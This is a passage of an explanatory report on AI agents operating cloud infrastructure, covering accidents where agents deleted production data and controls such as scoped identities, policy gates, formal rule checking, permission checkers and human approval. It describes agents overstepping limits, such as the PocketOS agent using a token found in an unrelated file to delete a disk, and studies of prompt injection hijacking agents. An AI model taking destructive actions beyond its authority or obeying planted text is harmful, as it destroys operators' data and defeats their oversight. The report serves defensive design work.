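The accidents also differ in how likely a person or a conventional script would have been to cause them. At PocketOS, a conventional script would have hit the mismatched credential, reported an error and stopped, rather than searching other files for a token. A developer might have searched, but would be unlikely to delete a disk to fix a login problem. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev made the same mistake as the agent in the sense that he read its proposal and found it sensible, although the agent's swap of the state file had made it dangerous. Public accounts of the Kiro incident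 do not describe the original fault, so nobody outside Amazon can say whether deleting the environment was reasonable.

Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from human operators. People who type a command know why they are typing it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Abdelwahab adds that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things, and that they stop to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to carry on. The first point fits PocketOS well. The others somewhat overstate how reliable people are, since GitLab's engineer confused two machines late at night.

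The parties to these disputes also have reasons to favour particular causes. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames the role. Railway, which sells cloud hosting to people who use agents, stresses the agent's judgment along with its own old interface. Crane, who lost customers' data, blames Cursor and Railway. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, however, Grigorev takes responsibility instead of blaming the AI.

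### Why these cases give no error rate

Four accidents in ten months cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody has published how many changes agents made in that time.

The count of accidents is also incomplete and biased. The Kiro outage became public two months late because employees spoke to a newspaper, and Amazon says that no customer had enquired about it. Similar outages elsewhere may never become public. But a story about an AI agent that destroys a company's data and then writes a confession spreads much more widely than one about an engineer who makes the same mistake. 6abc counted more than 6.8 million views of Crane's post within days. A reader who compares headlines will therefore overestimate how much of the damage comes from agents.

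Small operations are also overrepresented among the victims who wrote publicly about their own incidents. Grigorev kept a new website and a live course platform in one Terraform setup, and Lemkin was building an application on a platform that did not yet separate test data from live data. A bank with separate cloud accounts and a board that approves changes might have fewer such accidents, or might only publish fewer.

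## How should an agent's identity and permissions be set up?

In all four accidents, the agent's credentials allowed the damaging command. A company can prevent this by deciding, before an agent starts work, which identity it uses, what that identity may do and for how long. These decisions also determine whether anyone can later find out what the agent did.

### From registration to withdrawal

For an agent that repairs network routes for an online shop, a company would take these steps:

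1. It lists the agent in an inventory, with its purpose and the systems it works on.
2. It gives the agent an identity that no other program or person uses.
3. It names a person who answers for the agent.
4. It grants the rights that the work needs.
5. It records every command the agent sends.
6. It reviews the rights at intervals, withdraws those the agent no longer needs, and deletes the identity when the agent retires.

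ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, recommends an inventory of agents, a separate identity for each one and regular certification of its access. Certification depends on the inventory, because nobody will review an agent that is missing from it. A reviewer who finds an odd permission also needs someone to ask about it.

As of December 2026, Microsoft's identity service, Entra, supports much of this sequence. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* defines a sponsor as the person accountable for an agent's purpose, lifecycle and access reviews. If the sponsor leaves, Entra can transfer the role automatically. Entra Diff, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview feature that lets companies require periodic reconfirmation of each agent and act on inactive ones.

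Many companies have not settled who is responsible for AI agents' access. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Of these, 28% said the security team leads on agents' access, 21% said development, and only 9% said the team that manages identities. A third did not know how often their company replaces its agents' credentials.

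### Whose name the agent works under

An agent can use an engineer's credentials, a service account (an identity made for software) that it shares with other programs, or an identity of its own that acts for a named person:

| Identity | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineer's own credentials** | No setup, and the agent can do whatever the engineer can | The agent gets every right the engineer has collected, and the log shows one name for both |
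| **A shared service account** | Works when no engineer is logged in, with one set of rights to maintain | One leaked key exposes everything the account can reach, and the log doesn't show which program acted or who asked |
| **A separate identity acting for a named person** | The log names both, and the company can withdraw the agent's rights without touching the person's | More setup, and more reliance on the service that issues the identities |

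In the same survey, 31% of organisations let agents work under human identities, 43% used shared service accounts, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to a particular piece of software but don't necessarily name a person. The answers overlap because many organisations apparently use more than one arrangement.

Engineers often give an agent their own credentials because it is quick. The access software company Britive, in *Agentic AI is Redefining Identity Security in the Cloud* (2025), predicts that people will do this when no proper process exists. A slow process can have the same effect. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report, based on interviews with 154 executives, which warns that some teams stop asking permission if they have to wait a month for approval to run a two-week experiment.

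Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a working demonstration of the third option, in which a security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server:

1. The analyst logged in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.
2. The agent exchanged that login for a token carrying both the analyst's identity and its own. Without the analyst's login, the token could not have existed.
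3. Okta's access system checked the token against its policy and issued a certificate for that session.
4. A gateway used the certificate to connect the agent to the server. The agent never held a credential it could read.

The whole process took 37 seconds. In testing, the agent eventually agreed to examine a program's memory map, which the policy did not permit, and the server blocked the command. Okta sells this system and ran the demonstration in its own lab, so the result shows the design can work but not how reliable it is in daily use.

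The design also requires an analyst to log in, so it doesn't suit an agent that is triggered by an alarm at night and can't wait for one. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* therefore distinguishes delegated access, which uses a person's rights, from autonomous access, which uses rights given directly to the agent. With autonomous access, the company can still look up the agent's sponsor, but nobody requested the specific repair.

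Separate identities can still share a weak point. In Entra, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. Its blueprint, the template it was created from, obtains tokens for it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that stolen blueprint credentials may therefore affect every agent made from that blueprint. A company can reduce this risk by creating agents with powerful rights from a separate blueprint.

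### Why least privilege is hard for an investigation

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the rights its job needs. For a script that restores a route, an engineer can work out those rights by reading the code and listing its commands. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that this method fails for agents because a language model can behave like any number of programs, so there is no fixed code to derive the list from.

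An investigation is especially hard to predict because each finding changes what the agent needs to read next. A slow checkout page might lead it to a database, a full disk or a missing route. AWS warns that its operations agent may miss causes in supporting infrastructure if customers restrict its access too narrowly.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A classic access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach. A token that could only read that repository would suit this task but would not be enough for the next one, repairing a failing build.

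Even when the task is known, there may be no single smallest set of rights. An agent trying to find out who deleted a route could read the account's change log or the network team's tickets. Either might be enough, but each exposes information that the other doesn't, so someone has to choose between them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such alternatives for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks.

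Software could work out which permissions each task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions a task needed from its description, using 600 tasks from a fictional company. Limits set by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted excess exposure, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of the test tasks were left without a permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those wrongly removed permissions as successes. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same job, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted unneeded permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

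The necessary rights would probably be harder to identify in a live incident, since "checkout is slow" gives much less indication of them than a typical office request does. Tighter limits also have drawbacks even when they are correct. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under typical company restrictions and found that every agent succeeded less often, used more tokens (units of text that the customer pays for), or both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such limits by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

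A company can avoid much of the difficulty of setting an agent's permissions by separating read access from write access, as AWS does for its own agent. The agent needs broad read access while it looks for the cause of a problem, but the required change is known by the time it proposes a repair, so a single write permission is enough.

Broad read access exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which text planted in something it reads, such as a log or ticket, redirects what it does. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository could lead an agent to publish its user's private repositories. An investigating agent should therefore have access only to the secrets and customer records it needs, and few ways to send data outside the company.

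### What a thief gains from a leaked token

An agent with standing access holds its rights all the time, whether or not a task needs them. With just-in-time access, the agent receives rights for one task and loses them when it ends. A short-lived credential is a key that expires after minutes or hours. Companies often combine just-in-time access with short-lived credentials, but an agent can also have a short-lived key to standing rights.

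Suppose an agent repairs a route between 02:00 and 02:10, and its token ends up in a log file:

| Arrangement | A thief finds the token at 02:05 | A thief finds it at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing access, permanent key** | Can do everything the agent can, until someone cancels the key | The same |
| **Standing access, one-hour token** | Can do everything the agent can, until 03:00 | Can do nothing |
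| **Just-in-time access to one route table, token expires with the task** | Can change one route table until 02:10 | Can do nothing |

The second and third arrangements also differ if the thief takes over the agent's computer instead of copying a token. Standing access lets the thief request a new token every hour, while just-in-time access requires a new grant. That requirement is an obstacle only if the system that issues grants checks that a task justifies the grant.

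The token PocketOS's agent found belonged in the first row. Such keys are common. Tenable (2026), a security software vendor, found in data from cloud systems that 65% of organisations had unused or unreplaced cloud credentials.

Just-in-time access adds some delay. An automatic check may take seconds, as at Okta, but approval by a person can take much longer at night. If the rights expire too early, the agent may stop with a repair half finished. If the service that issues them fails during an outage, the agent can't work at all, and engineers need emergency access that doesn't depend on that service.

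Within a single task, an agent can also keep a right after the step that justified it has ended. *Lingering Authority* (2026) names this problem in its title and proposes withdrawing each right as its step ends. The route agent would then lose its write permission before it starts to verify the repair. This would have prevented some of the unnecessary further changes seen in *Incident-Arena*.

### How three policies combine

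In AWS, several policies can apply to one command. The following example uses simplified notation, with an asterisk for "every action":

```
Role policy       ALLOW  network:*  server:*  identity:*   on everything
Boundary          ALLOW  *                                on everything
                  DENY   identity:*                       on everything
Session policy    ALLOW  network:CreateRoute              on shop-route-table
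```

The role policy is broad. The permissions boundary, which caps the role, excludes every change to identities and their rights. The session policy permits one kind of change to one route table. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the rule for combining them, which is that the agent can do only what all three allow:

effective right = role policy ∩ boundary ∩ session policy = `network:CreateRoute` on `shop-route-table`

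| Command | Role policy | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a route to the shop's table | Allows | Allows | Allows | Runs |
| Add a route to a shared table | Allows | Allows | Does not allow | Rejected |
| Stop a server | Allows | Allows | Does not allow | Rejected |
| Create a user | Allows | Denies | Does not allow | Rejected |
| Delete a database | Does not allow | Allows | Does not allow | Rejected |

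The session policy already rules out identity changes, but it applies to only one session. If a programming error starts the next session with a policy that is too broad, or with none, the boundary still blocks identity changes.

The boundary needs protection from the people and programs it limits. In AWS's example, an administrator lets a colleague create users only if each new user has a specified boundary, and denies the colleague the right to remove boundaries or edit the policies behind them. The colleague can still create a user with access to storage that the colleague can't access. An agent with the right to create identities could also give them access it lacks.

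An explicit denial is stronger than a missing permission, although both lead to rejection in the table. Some AWS resources have policies of their own. If the policy on a stored password names the agent's session directly, and both are in the same account, the agent can read the password even if its boundary and session policy don't allow it. An explicit denial in any of these policies would still block it. Companies should therefore write their most important prohibitions as denials, as AWS does in a sample boundary that protects a log store and a live server.

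These policies can't check whether a route is correct. The agent in the example could add a route to the right table but give it the wrong destination, and catching that error requires a check on the command itself. The layers also take work to maintain, and when the control plane rejects a legitimate repair, an engineer may have to search several policies during an outage to find out why.

### Separate accounts, hidden secrets, labelled logs and protected backups

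A company can put its test and live systems in separate cloud accounts. Credentials for the test account then cannot access live systems unless someone grants them permission, so a mistake like the one at PocketOS stays in the test account. But the company has to maintain two matching sets of networks, roles and monitoring, and if they differ, tests can miss faults, as they did at Atlassian.

Separate accounts help little if the agent can find a key to the live account. Companies can keep keys in a secrets store and have a gateway add them to the agent's requests, as in Okta's demonstration. This stops the agent from using a key it happens to find or copying one into a log, but the agent can still misuse whatever access the gateway permits. Someone also has to run the gateway and search old files for forgotten keys.

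Labelling an agent's actions in logs helps investigators more than it prevents accidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. As of April 2026, the tool servers that AWS runs for customers label every call an agent makes through them. A policy can check for the label, so a company can let an engineer delete a table but reject the same command from the engineer's agent. AWS notes that companies that run their own tool servers have to add the labels in code. An unlabelled command may still come from an agent that has bypassed the tool server. Giving the agent a separate role avoids this ambiguity, provided the agent cannot access the engineer's credentials. The agent should also not be able to alter or delete the logs.

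Backups protect against mistakes that every other measure has missed, but PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost access to their backups along with their databases. It is safest to keep copies in another account and explicitly deny the agent permission to delete them. This means paying for extra storage, using a slower procedure to delete old copies, and testing that the copies can be restored. Several copies of different ages are better than one, since an agent might corrupt data for days before anyone notices.

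### How common are excess rights?

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 70% of respondents said their organisation gives AI more access than a person in the same job would get (51% said "slightly" more and 19% "significantly" more). Eleven Market Research conducted the survey by telephone with 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025. The answers are respondents' impressions, not counts of permissions, and they cover AI in infrastructure generally, including chat tools. Teleport, which commissioned the survey, sells identity software.

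Teleport also reports incident rates of 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI and 17% at those with least privilege, and calls this its most important finding. If the first group is the 70% and the second is everyone else, the overall rate would be

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

That almost exactly matches the 59% of organisations that had confirmed or suspected an AI-related incident, so the 76% probably includes suspected incidents. Only 35% of organisations had a confirmed incident.

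The difference between the groups also doesn't show that excess rights caused the incidents. Companies that use AI more heavily may both grant it more access and have more incidents, and a company that investigates an incident is more likely to discover excess rights. The same survey found a 72% incident rate among organisations confident in their AI deployment and 33% among the others, but confidence probably doesn't cause incidents. The way the control plane checks each command is a better argument for narrow rights.

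Several other studies measured excess rights or asked about them. Besides the Cloud Security Alliance and Tenable, they include Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) and an academic study, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*:

| Source | Evidence | Finding | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 survey responses | 74% say agents often get more access than necessary | Aembit, which paid for it and helped write the questions, sells agent identity software |
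| Tenable | Data from cloud systems, 2025 | 18% of organisations gave AI services administrator rights that they rarely audit | Sells security software |
| Oso | 3.6 billion permissions in workers' business applications | 96% unused over 90 days | Oso sells permissions software, and its partner Cyera sells data security |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | 789 open-source AWS applications | 47.7% had excess permissions | None apparent; university researchers |

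Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study is the most useful for cloud permissions because it compared each application's code with its policy. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. A minority of very broad policies inflates the first figure, since a single asterisk can grant all 106 actions in AWS's storage service. More than half of the applications had no unneeded permissions, but 18.8% had some that could help an attacker gain further rights. Applications whose functions all shared one policy had many more unneeded permissions than those that gave each function its own, which is also an argument against shared accounts for agents. The applications were ordinary programs from public repositories, so the study doesn't show how common unneeded permissions are among agents in company accounts.

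Oso's 96% figure comes mostly from workers who took no action in an application during the 90 days. Workers who took some action left 83% of their permissions unused. But an unused permission may still be necessary. An agent might go years without using its permission to restore a backup, and a review that removed every permission unused for 90 days would leave it unable to restore one after an outage.

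## What can check an agent's action before it runs?

Narrow roles and session policies limit how far an agent's mistake can spread, but within those limits they allow bad commands as well as good ones. Each action therefore needs a separate check before it runs.

An agent with valid rights may misread the situation, as many did in the benchmarks. Prompt injection may also make it use its own valid credentials to do what an attacker wants.

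### How often planted text redirects an agent

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured this in March. They connected agents to ten real tool servers, programs through which an agent uses outside services. Three of the servers managed cloud infrastructure, and the others handled files, email, travel and the like. Together they offered 122 tools that need sensitive rights. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and 50 hijacking requests with goals such as leaking data or disrupting infrastructure. The researchers combined each ordinary request with five hijacking requests chosen at random, which made 500 attacks for each model and agent design:

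| Model | Attacks that succeed when the agent chooses each step as it goes | Attacks that succeed when the agent first writes a full plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| **Average** | **90.55%** | **79.05%** |

Planning helped three of the four models, probably because an agent with a plan can recognise a request that isn't part of the plan. This benefit may be hard to get during an outage, when each finding changes what the agent should look at next.

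Each attack started with the hostile text already in front of the agent, presented with a plausible reason, and the researchers added no defences, so these percentages are not the chance that someone will hijack an agent in daily use. The models are also older than those companies use in December 2026, and newer ones may resist better. But the results are a strong reason not to rely on a model's own caution when it has powerful permissions.

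### How a policy gate works

A policy gate is a check outside the agent that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. For the agent that repairs routes, it could work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action as a structured request, which names the operation, the route table, the destination and the gateway.
2. The request goes to the gate, which holds the credentials for the cloud. The agent has none of its own.
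3. The gate compares the request with its rules. One rule might allow new routes only in the shop's table, and only to gateways on a list.
4. If the rules allow the request, the gate sends it to the control plane. If they don't, the gate returns a refusal, and the agent can try something else or call an engineer.
5. The gate records the request and its decision.

A gate can check details that a role usually leaves open, such as the amount of a refund. In an example an AWS executive gave VentureBeat, a customer service agent may refund up to $100 and must pass anything larger to a person. Planted text can subvert a model's reasoning, so AWS put the check outside the agent, where a fixed rule gives the same result whatever the model has read.

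The gate can check only the actions that pass through it. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents' changes, lists the ways around the gate that a company has to find and restrict, including direct programming interfaces, remote sessions, subagents and inherited tokens. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in an unrelated file and could have used it to bypass a gate.

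AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presents such controls as an answer to compounding errors. In a keynote reported in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is closer to 37%). A gate doesn't necessarily raise that success rate. If the agent chooses a forbidden command at step 600, the gate prevents the damage, but the task remains unfinished unless the agent finds a correct way to continue. A company therefore still needs an accurate agent to complete repairs.

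### AWS Greenlight and what a proof covers

Ordinary gates enforce whatever rules they receive, including rules that contradict each other or leave a gap. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on 1 December 2026, also checks the rules themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

1. Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination by default, and the team decides which connections to allow.
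2. The team picks source material, such as written procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict, and paths by which the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and accepts or rejects it.
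5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, which blocks any tool call that violates them.

Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. An agent with 20 tools can call them in 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five calls. A team could test only a small part of these, but a proof covers them all. This matters most for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending messages outside the company.

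A proof that an agent cannot break a rule covers only the rule as written. In an example from AWS, reported by Faye (2026) in *AWS executives*, an airline makes 100,000 rebookings a day, so a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. Greenlight proposed a rule against stranding any passenger, then proved that the agent could not break it. But the protection this gives depends on how "stranded" is defined. If it means "without a booking", the agent could book a family onto four separate flights next week and still follow the rule.

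The same can happen with the missing route. Suppose a team writes this rule:

> The agent may add a route to the shop's table if the same route existed there within the past 24 hours.

Greenlight might then prove that no sequence of tool calls lets the agent add any other route. The proof would be correct, but the gate would still let the agent restore the allowed route if a security engineer had removed it an hour ago to isolate an intruder. A better rule would also require that no security incident is open on that network, but someone has to think of that condition, and the gate needs a reliable way to check it.

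Greenlight's proofs also rest on assumptions that AWS sets out in its documentation. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that the analysis assumes tools did what they report. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't detect the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The permission check covers only the gateway that the customer names, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one. Some questions produce no answer.

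Dickson argues more broadly that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent but not that it is right. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in AWS's own *Prove It, Part 2*, where they promise "full coverage" at a fraction of the cost of checking by hand. That coverage extends only to policies a company has translated into formal logic, and many companies keep theirs in documents or in the memories of a few long-serving employees. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers "need your help" to put the new tools into practice. As of early December, named users such as Delta Air Lines were describing plans for Greenlight and had no results to report.

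### Permission checkers that use a language model

Some requests are too varied for fixed rules. Several coding agents therefore have an automatic mode in which a second language model, the permission checker, allows or blocks each proposed action depending on whether it fits what the user asked for. If an action is blocked, the agent receives a notice and can try another way.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, November 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. For each task, the benchmark lists the targets that the agent may change. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's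 files, and the checker approved. When the researchers added that the agent may delete only the user's own files, the checker blocked the same action.

They counted two kinds of error:

miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions

false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

The catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer stops, is 100% minus the miss rate if every out-of-scope action counts as harmful. The researchers recorded the agents' proposed actions and had each checker judge them again, first with the original request and then with a sentence that stated the permitted environment, owner and component:

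| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. They were also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions when the agent first proposed them, then 10 and 16 of the same 24 in two later rounds.

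The checkers had too little information to avoid most of these misses. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a person with the same information would also have had to guess.

A more capable checker did not solve the problem. Switching the checker to a stronger model from the same company raised Codex's misses from 77 to 82 of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the checker's detailed questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

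More information did help once the scope was clear. A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is. The tool output does, but the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read it. In one test given to nine models, stating the scope reduced the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%. Codex's checker approved some actions even when it had rated them as poorly authorised. In one run it approved 16 of 30 such medium-risk actions, mostly on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

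When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence stating the scope, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Codex's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 34% to 99%.

The researchers took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. A company's own statements would have gaps. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately vague, and none of the out-of-scope actions came from an attack. Still, a sentence that names the environment, owner and component is quick to write, and a company can put it in a standing policy so that engineers don't have to remember it. Where the cloud already labels each resource with its owner and environment, a policy gate can enforce the same limits without relying on a model's judgment.

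### Separation of duties and the work it refuses

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive change may not also approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied the rule to software in September with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the records. Jing tested the design on 313 prepared cases, which included ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised ones, and attempts to misuse an earlier approval:

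| Arrangement | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% |
| Gate and executor, no sandbox | 30.8% |
| Gate and executor, with a sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the gate. It blocks a command's effect, so it doesn't have to recognise a disguised command. Jing also tried telling models to ask for approval before dangerous actions, without a gate to enforce the instruction, and found this a weak control.

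The full design also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, which matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 legitimate actions and 10 harmful ones. At Jing's rates, the gate and sandbox stop about 9 of the harmful actions and 111 of the legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. An engineer who has to review every refusal would spend most of that time releasing legitimate actions, and may begin to release refused actions without checking them.

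A company can reduce false refusals by loosening the rules, but more attacks may then succeed. Jing measured this trade-off for one system, which a single researcher built and tested on an ordinary computer. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox instead of a model of it, the overall success rate was almost the same, at 7.6%, but many individual cases had different outcomes. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the design would handle any particular kind of command.

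### Tying an approval to what runs

A check offers little protection if the agent can run something other than what was approved. Jing's first version approved a description of the action, so an agent could change the file behind it before it ran. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, which Jing fixed by making each approval valid only once.

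An honest agent can also run an approved action twice. Suppose an engineer approves a request for two more servers. The agent sends the command, but the connection fails before a reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the servers exist. If the first command worked and the agent sends it again, the company gets four new servers instead of two.

KedgeFlow, a system by He and Yu, is designed for cases like this one. Approval creates a signed, single-use permission that names the exact action, target and values. A gateway marks the permission as used before it sends the command, so if the reply is lost and the agent tries again, the gateway sends nothing. KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown until a query shows what happened. The drawback is that if the first command never arrived, the repair has to wait for that query and a new approval.

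KedgeFlow makes sure that an approved action runs at most once and in the approved form. In tests using a mock cloud system on one machine, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions led to exactly one successful use of each, and a retry after a lost reply sent no second command. KedgeFlow doesn't check whether an action should have been approved, so it authorised a harmful change when He and Yu deliberately gave it a lax policy.

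An approval can also become outdated. In June, He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, had proposed attaching a certificate to each approval. The certificate names the exact action, the version of the policy, the identity that may run it and a time window. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision, such as measurements and tickets. A broker, the only program with credentials to make changes, checks the certificate again just before it acts. For an approved firewall change, the broker would respond like this:

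| Between approval and execution | What the broker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alters the range of addresses | The action differs from the certificate | Stops |
| A colleague edits the same firewall | The live system no longer matches the evidence | Stops |
| The company withdraws earlier approvals during an incident | The certificate is out of date | Stops |
| The time window closes | The certificate has expired | Stops |
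| Nothing relevant changes | Everything matches | Runs |

The design also directs riskier actions to stricter checks, using a score

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

where B is the blast radius, P the extra privileges needed, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard the action is to reverse, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Engineers set the weights α to η by comparing the scores with expert judgments of past incidents. He and Yu tried a prototype on 2,500 requests, which showed that the design can run but not that it prevents outages.

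It is hard to decide how closely the live system must match the evidence for an action. Measurements change every minute during an outage, so a strict comparison would block good repairs, but a loose one could allow a repair for a fault that someone has already fixed.

Checking each action separately also isn't enough when several agents work at once. In another of He and Yu's examples, a service has three servers and needs two. Two agents each get approval to remove a different server. Either removal is safe alone, but together they leave one server running. KedgeFlow doesn't yet prevent this. The system that removes servers has to check, at the time of each removal, that the minimum number will remain, as AWS's tool has done since the S3 outage of 2017.

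### Rehearsals and small first steps

Some mistakes show up only when an action runs, so a team can run it somewhere harmless first. The Decoder reports that AWS added this ability to its operations agent at its New York summit in 2026. The agent can test AI-written code in copies of the live environment before release. These tests are better at catching errors in code than errors in data, like the wrong identifiers in the Atlassian accident.

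Staged rollout can catch errors that a rehearsal misses, but the decision to continue should depend on the error rates customers experience, not on the agent's own report. Some actions can't be staged, such as deleting a database or changing a shared route table, which affects every application that uses the table.

### Agents that review other agents

A company that wants a second opinion at night without waking anyone might ask another agent. Whether this helps depends on why the first agent was wrong. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action in

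0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases.

If one reviewer misses 20% of out-of-scope actions because it has no rule about whose files the agent may delete, a second reviewer without that rule will miss the same actions, and the miss rate will stay at 20%. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is common, since 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions happened because a rule was missing. Using another company's model as the second reviewer wouldn't supply the rule.

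Agents may also work less carefully when others share the task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) reported that agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems than agents working alone. Having them criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. The study used software and consulting tasks, so the effect may differ for an agent whose only job is to approve cloud commands.

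Separation of duties can also fail between agents. An industry analysis that Jing quotes points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. A reviewing agent therefore needs its own identity and should not be able to propose changes, and the proposing agent should not be able to choose its reviewer.

Reviewing agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Yang and colleagues found that checkers judge better when they can read tool outputs, but an attacker would plant text in those same outputs, and the experiment did not test checkers on planted text. It is probably safer to give the reviewer a few facts looked up directly from the cloud, such as a resource's owner and environment, and to withhold raw logs and tickets.

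## Does a human approval step catch harmful actions?

When fixed rules can't determine whether an action is safe, the usual solution is to ask a person. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people reviewing a coding agent's commands stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones. Engineers who approve changes to live cloud systems may do better or worse, depending on what information each request includes and how many requests they see.

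### What approval requires of a person

An approval step catches a harmful action only if the approver notices the request, understands it, knows the state of the system, has time to think, and is free to refuse. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, an engineer who is asleep won't notice the request. During an outage, an engineer may feel pressure to approve a repair, because refusing it may mean having to justify every further minute of downtime, while few colleagues will question an approval.

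Reviewers can't tell what they are approving when a prompt shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 105 of them to weak user review. In 80 reports the user had switched prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

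An approver can understand a proposed action without knowing the system's state. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev understood the agent's proposal but didn't know that the agent had swapped the state file.

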